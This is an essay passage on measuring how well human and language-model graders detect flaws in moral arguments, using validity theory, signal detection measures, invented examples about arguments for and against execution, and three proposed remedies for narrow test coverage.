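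Govier sees a dilemma in whether to include contestable items. Leaving them out makes the answer key more reliable but narrows the test, which weakens the inference to a general ability. Including them broadens the test but weakens the earlier inferences. Even in the carefully constructed Cornell Level Z test, she questioned seven of the 52 items.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), uses the term "construct underrepresentation" for a test that leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. The opposite problem is that scores partly reflect something else, as when poor readers lose marks on a history test. A test of agreed flaws keeps graders' ethical views from affecting the scores, but it does so by covering less of moral judgment.

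According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, validity belongs to an interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself. (The validity of an argument is a different concept.) So a detection rate of 90 percent may be good evidence that a grader can find invalid steps but poor evidence that the grader can judge moral arguments.

### The limits that arithmetic sets

A grader's detection rate on agreed flaws may reveal little about its overall detection rate. Let *u* be the share of real weaknesses in moral arguments that belong to the agreed types, *d* the grader's detection rate on those types, and *x* its unknown detection rate on the rest. The overall detection rate is *ud* + (1 − *u*)*x*.

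Suppose *u* is 0.2, so that one weakness in five is of an agreed type. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate could be anywhere in these ranges:

| Detection rate on agreed types | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

If agreed flaws make up a fifth of all weaknesses, a grader who finds 90 percent of the agreed flaws might find only 18 percent of all weaknesses, while a grader who finds 30 percent might find 86 percent. The second grader finds more weaknesses overall if their detection rate on the other weaknesses is more than 15 percentage points higher than the first grader's. With these two scores, the first grader is certain to have found more overall only if agreed flaws make up more than five-eighths of all weaknesses.

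The value of 0.2 is illustrative, though the share may well be small. In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, for instance, contradictions accounted for about 12 percent of the failures. The calculation also assumes that graders detect natural flaws of the agreed types as often as planted ones.

A deeper problem is that *u* and *x* may have no neutral values. People with different ethical views disagree about which omissions are weaknesses, so they would disagree about how many weaknesses a grader missed.

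Arithmetic alone doesn't support Govier's asymmetry, because the grader with the low score could still be excellent at everything else. A low score is decisive only if a grader has to be able to find simple flaws in order to judge hard ones. One way to make this condition precise is to assume that *x* is never higher than *d*. A grader who finds 30 percent of the agreed flaws then finds at most 30 percent of all weaknesses, which rules out a good grader. A grader who finds 90 percent of the agreed flaws could still be a bad one, because the overall rate could be anywhere from 18 to 90 percent.

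### Whether simple flaws come first

Govier's point that nobody without the minimum skills is a critical thinker is partly about what "critical thinker" means. Someone without those skills may still judge some hard questions well. A nurse might miss a case of affirming the consequent, yet immediately see that an argument about telling patients the truth ignores what a frightened patient can take in.

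The premise is most plausible when the hard judgment includes the simple one. To judge how much an objection damages an argument, a grader has to know whether the conclusion depends on the claim under attack. If a retributivist's argument contains a false sentence that the conclusion doesn't depend on, a grader who misses this will overrate an objection to that sentence. By contrast, deciding whether the risk of executing an innocent person outweighs the lives that execution might save does not seem to require skill with conditionals.

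Questions that are easy for people aren't always easy for language models. On *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic, the model Qwen3-8B-Base answered 58 percent of the easy questions correctly, 50 percent of the medium ones and 73 percent of the hard ones. The best models came closer to the expected pattern, scoring about seven points lower on hard questions than on easy ones. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' mistakes on South Korean university entrance exams in mathematics with students' error rates. More computation changed which questions the models got right as well as how many, and the match between human and model difficulty varied by model family.

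A simple task can also become hard for an irrelevant reason. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam. This hurt performance most on the problems that the models had rated easy. A grader might similarly miss a planted flaw because of a distracting detail in the passage. That miss would be weak evidence of how well the grader judges harder arguments.

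None of these studies tested moral arguments, so they cast doubt on the premise without refuting it. A tester could check the premise directly by asking many graders to find planted flaws and also to do a harder task, such as rating moral objections that experts have already discussed and rated. If the premise is true, almost no grader will do badly on the flaws and well on the harder task. Until someone runs this test, a low detection rate is a good reason not to rely on a grader to check the steps of an argument, but a weaker reason to ignore the grader's opinion of its moral considerations.

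### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A grader can raise the detection rate by objecting more often, so the rate is an incomplete measure even of how well graders find agreed flaws. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a grader's ability to tell flawed and unflawed arguments apart and their willingness to report a flaw. It assumes that each argument gives the grader some amount of evidence of a flaw, and that the grader reports one when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Flawed arguments tend to give more evidence than unflawed ones, but the amounts overlap.

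Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. (It is not the same as the detection rate *d* above.) The formula is:

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

Here "hits" is the detection rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Half the curve lies below its average, so *z*(0.50) is 0. Ninety percent lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so *z*(0.90) is 1.28. A grader who reports flaws equally often in flawed and unflawed arguments has a *d′* of 0.

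*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, also gives the standard formula for the threshold, called the criterion: *c* = −½ × (*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)). A positive *c* means that the grader is reluctant to object, and a negative *c* that the grader objects readily. Take two graders with these invented results:

| Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
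| 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.52 − (−1.64) = 2.2 | 0.6 |

The grader with the lower detection rate is better at telling flawed arguments from unflawed ones. The other finds more flaws because it objects more readily, but it also flags many arguments that have no flaw.

A model's threshold can depend on its instructions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judged answers to questions about videos after seeing example judgments. When most examples were acceptances, it accepted about 82 percent of the answers on each of two datasets, 27 and 16 points more than with other sets of examples. Examples that leaned equally far toward rejection did not make it stricter than people. A tester who shows a grader sample arguments should therefore use the same mix of flawed and unflawed ones every time.

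Small tests make *d′* unstable. With 40 unflawed arguments, a false alarm rate of 5 percent is two false alarms, and two more would lower the second grader's *d′* from 2.2 to 1.8. Perfect scores cause another problem because *z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. With this correction, a grader who makes no mistakes has a *d′* of about 4.5 on a test with 40 flawed and 40 unflawed arguments, but only 3.4 with ten of each. Perfect graders' scores are therefore comparable only on tests of the same length.

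The formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally in the two groups. It may vary more among flawed arguments if some flaws are obvious and others subtle. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a measure that allows for unequal variation, and another that makes no assumption about the shape of the curves. Both work better if graders say how confident they are instead of only answering yes or no.

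### Calculating partiality

Sensitivity and the criterion can also reveal partiality in mirrored arguments. Suppose three graders, Ines, Omar and Lena, judge the arguments for and against execution, with these invented results:

| Grader | Side argued | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | For execution | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Ines | Against execution | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
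| Omar | For execution | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Omar | Against execution | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Lena | For execution | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Lena | Against execution | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0 |

Ines, like the invented opponent of the death penalty who judged 40 arguments, objects more readily to arguments for execution, but her sensitivity is the same on both sides. If the tester pooled the two sides, Ines would have a detection rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 25 percent, the same as Lena, who treats both sides alike.

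Omar is equally willing to object to arguments on either side, but he is better at judging arguments for execution. He may read them more critically because he opposes execution, or their flaws may be easier to see. The tester can check by looking at graders who support execution. If they also do better on arguments for execution, the wording of those arguments probably makes the flaws easier to see.

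Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, propose a single number to measure the kind of bias Ines shows. They asked Germans whether claims about climate change and migration were true, and compared accuracy when the right answer suited the political left with accuracy when it suited the right. A tester could do the same with arguments about execution. The right answer suits opponents of execution when an argument for execution is flawed or an argument against it is unflawed. Ines is right in 90 percent of those cases, but in only 60 percent of the cases where the right answer suits supporters. Her score, *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.60), is 1.03. Omar and Lena both score 0, so a tester who uses this score should still compare sensitivity on the two sides.

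The first study by Stolp and colleagues had 446 participants and a final set of 20 claims. They estimated the reliability of scores on the full set by splitting the claims into two halves. The bias score was fairly reliable, at 0.65 where 1 would be perfect, but *d′* was not, at 0.23. The claims were about facts, not reasoning, but the result suggests that 20 arguments are too few to rank individual graders.

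Real people can have a bias like Ines's. Gampa and colleagues found that political views affected judgments of valid and invalid syllogisms about equally, which suggests that those views changed people's willingness to accept an argument more than their ability to assess it. In a second study, 1,489 people received brief training in logic before judging arguments on topics that included capital punishment. They were still biased afterward, though the study had no untrained group for comparison.

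### Three remedies

Planting flaws relative to a stated ethical framework is one way to make the test cover more. Suppose the author of a passage claims to judge punishments only by the total well-being of everyone affected, but then argues that the state ought to execute murderers because they deserve it, whatever the effect on anyone's well-being. In the mirrored passage, the author argues that the state ought not to execute murderers because execution violates the prisoner's dignity, again whatever the effect on well-being. Graders of any ethical view can see that neither reason counts under the stated framework.

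This differs from the Watson–Glaser test's instruction to read "should" as promoting the welfare of people in the United States. Govier objects that willingness to follow that instruction is a sign of poor critical thinking. Here the framework is the author's, and graders don't have to adopt it, even for the test. The remedy's main weakness is that many frameworks are themselves disputed. Kant thought murderers must die, but many later Kantians think execution violates human dignity. A tester who planted "execution is permissible" as a flaw in a Kantian argument would again be planting a contested moral claim. The method works best with frameworks that fit into a sentence or two, and it can't show whether graders recognize a framework's faults.

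A second remedy is to collect expert ratings of contested arguments and preserve the disagreement instead of averaging the ratings. *How People Reason About Stare Decisis* asked Americans to rate the argument in *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Among conservatives, 57 percent rated it very or extremely strong, compared with 12 percent of liberals. The average of those two figures, about 35 percent, describes neither group. These were not expert ratings, but experts can also divide along ethical lines. A tester should therefore record the raters' ethical views, let them discuss the argument to clear up misunderstandings, and keep the differences that remain. The tester could then ask a grader to predict how each group would rate the argument, or mark the grader down only for a rating outside the range that informed raters gave.

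Of the three remedies, only expert ratings provide evidence about the weaknesses that agreed flaws leave out. But they don't turn *x* into a detection rate, because a grader can match the experts and still be wrong. Matching them is also easy when their ratings vary widely. Cooper and colleagues' raters differed so much over the objection to relocating households by ethnic quota that a grader could give it almost any moderate score without penalty.

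The simplest remedy is to report results separately for each type of flaw. Bean and colleagues found that 61 percent of the tests they reviewed treated the ability they measured as having several parts. They recommend measuring each part separately and stating what the test excludes. A grader who finds 95 percent of the flaws in each of four types but only 10 percent of equivocations averages 78 percent across the five types, the same as one who finds 78 percent of every type. Messick notes that a total score lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, and discusses setting minimum requirements for each skill instead. Such minimums make sense if the grader has to check arguments for all five types.

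Detection rates for separate types of flaw are noisier than a combined rate. If 40 flawed arguments are divided evenly among five types, each type has only eight, so a single answer changes its detection rate by 12.5 percentage points. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 percent of the tests they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A tester who can include only 40 flawed arguments might do better to plant two types of flaw than five.

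Separate results for each type of flaw also let the tester check whether detecting them reflects a shared ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if scores on two mathematics tests correlated no better with each other than with scores on history trivia, it would be hard to claim they measured mathematical ability. Similarly, if scores for detecting invalid steps and equivocation correlate no better with each other than with spelling scores, the tester has no reason to combine them into one score for "moral reasoning".

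Reporting detection rates by type of flaw takes almost no extra work and should be standard, but it does not broaden the test. Including flaws relative to a framework broadens it a little and keeps a firm answer key. Adding expert ratings broadens it most, but they don't provide a firm answer key, so the tester should report them separately from the detection rates. A grader's report might then give hits and false alarms for each type of flaw and each side of the execution debate, followed by a comparison with expert ratings on contested objections, with no overall mark for moral judgment.
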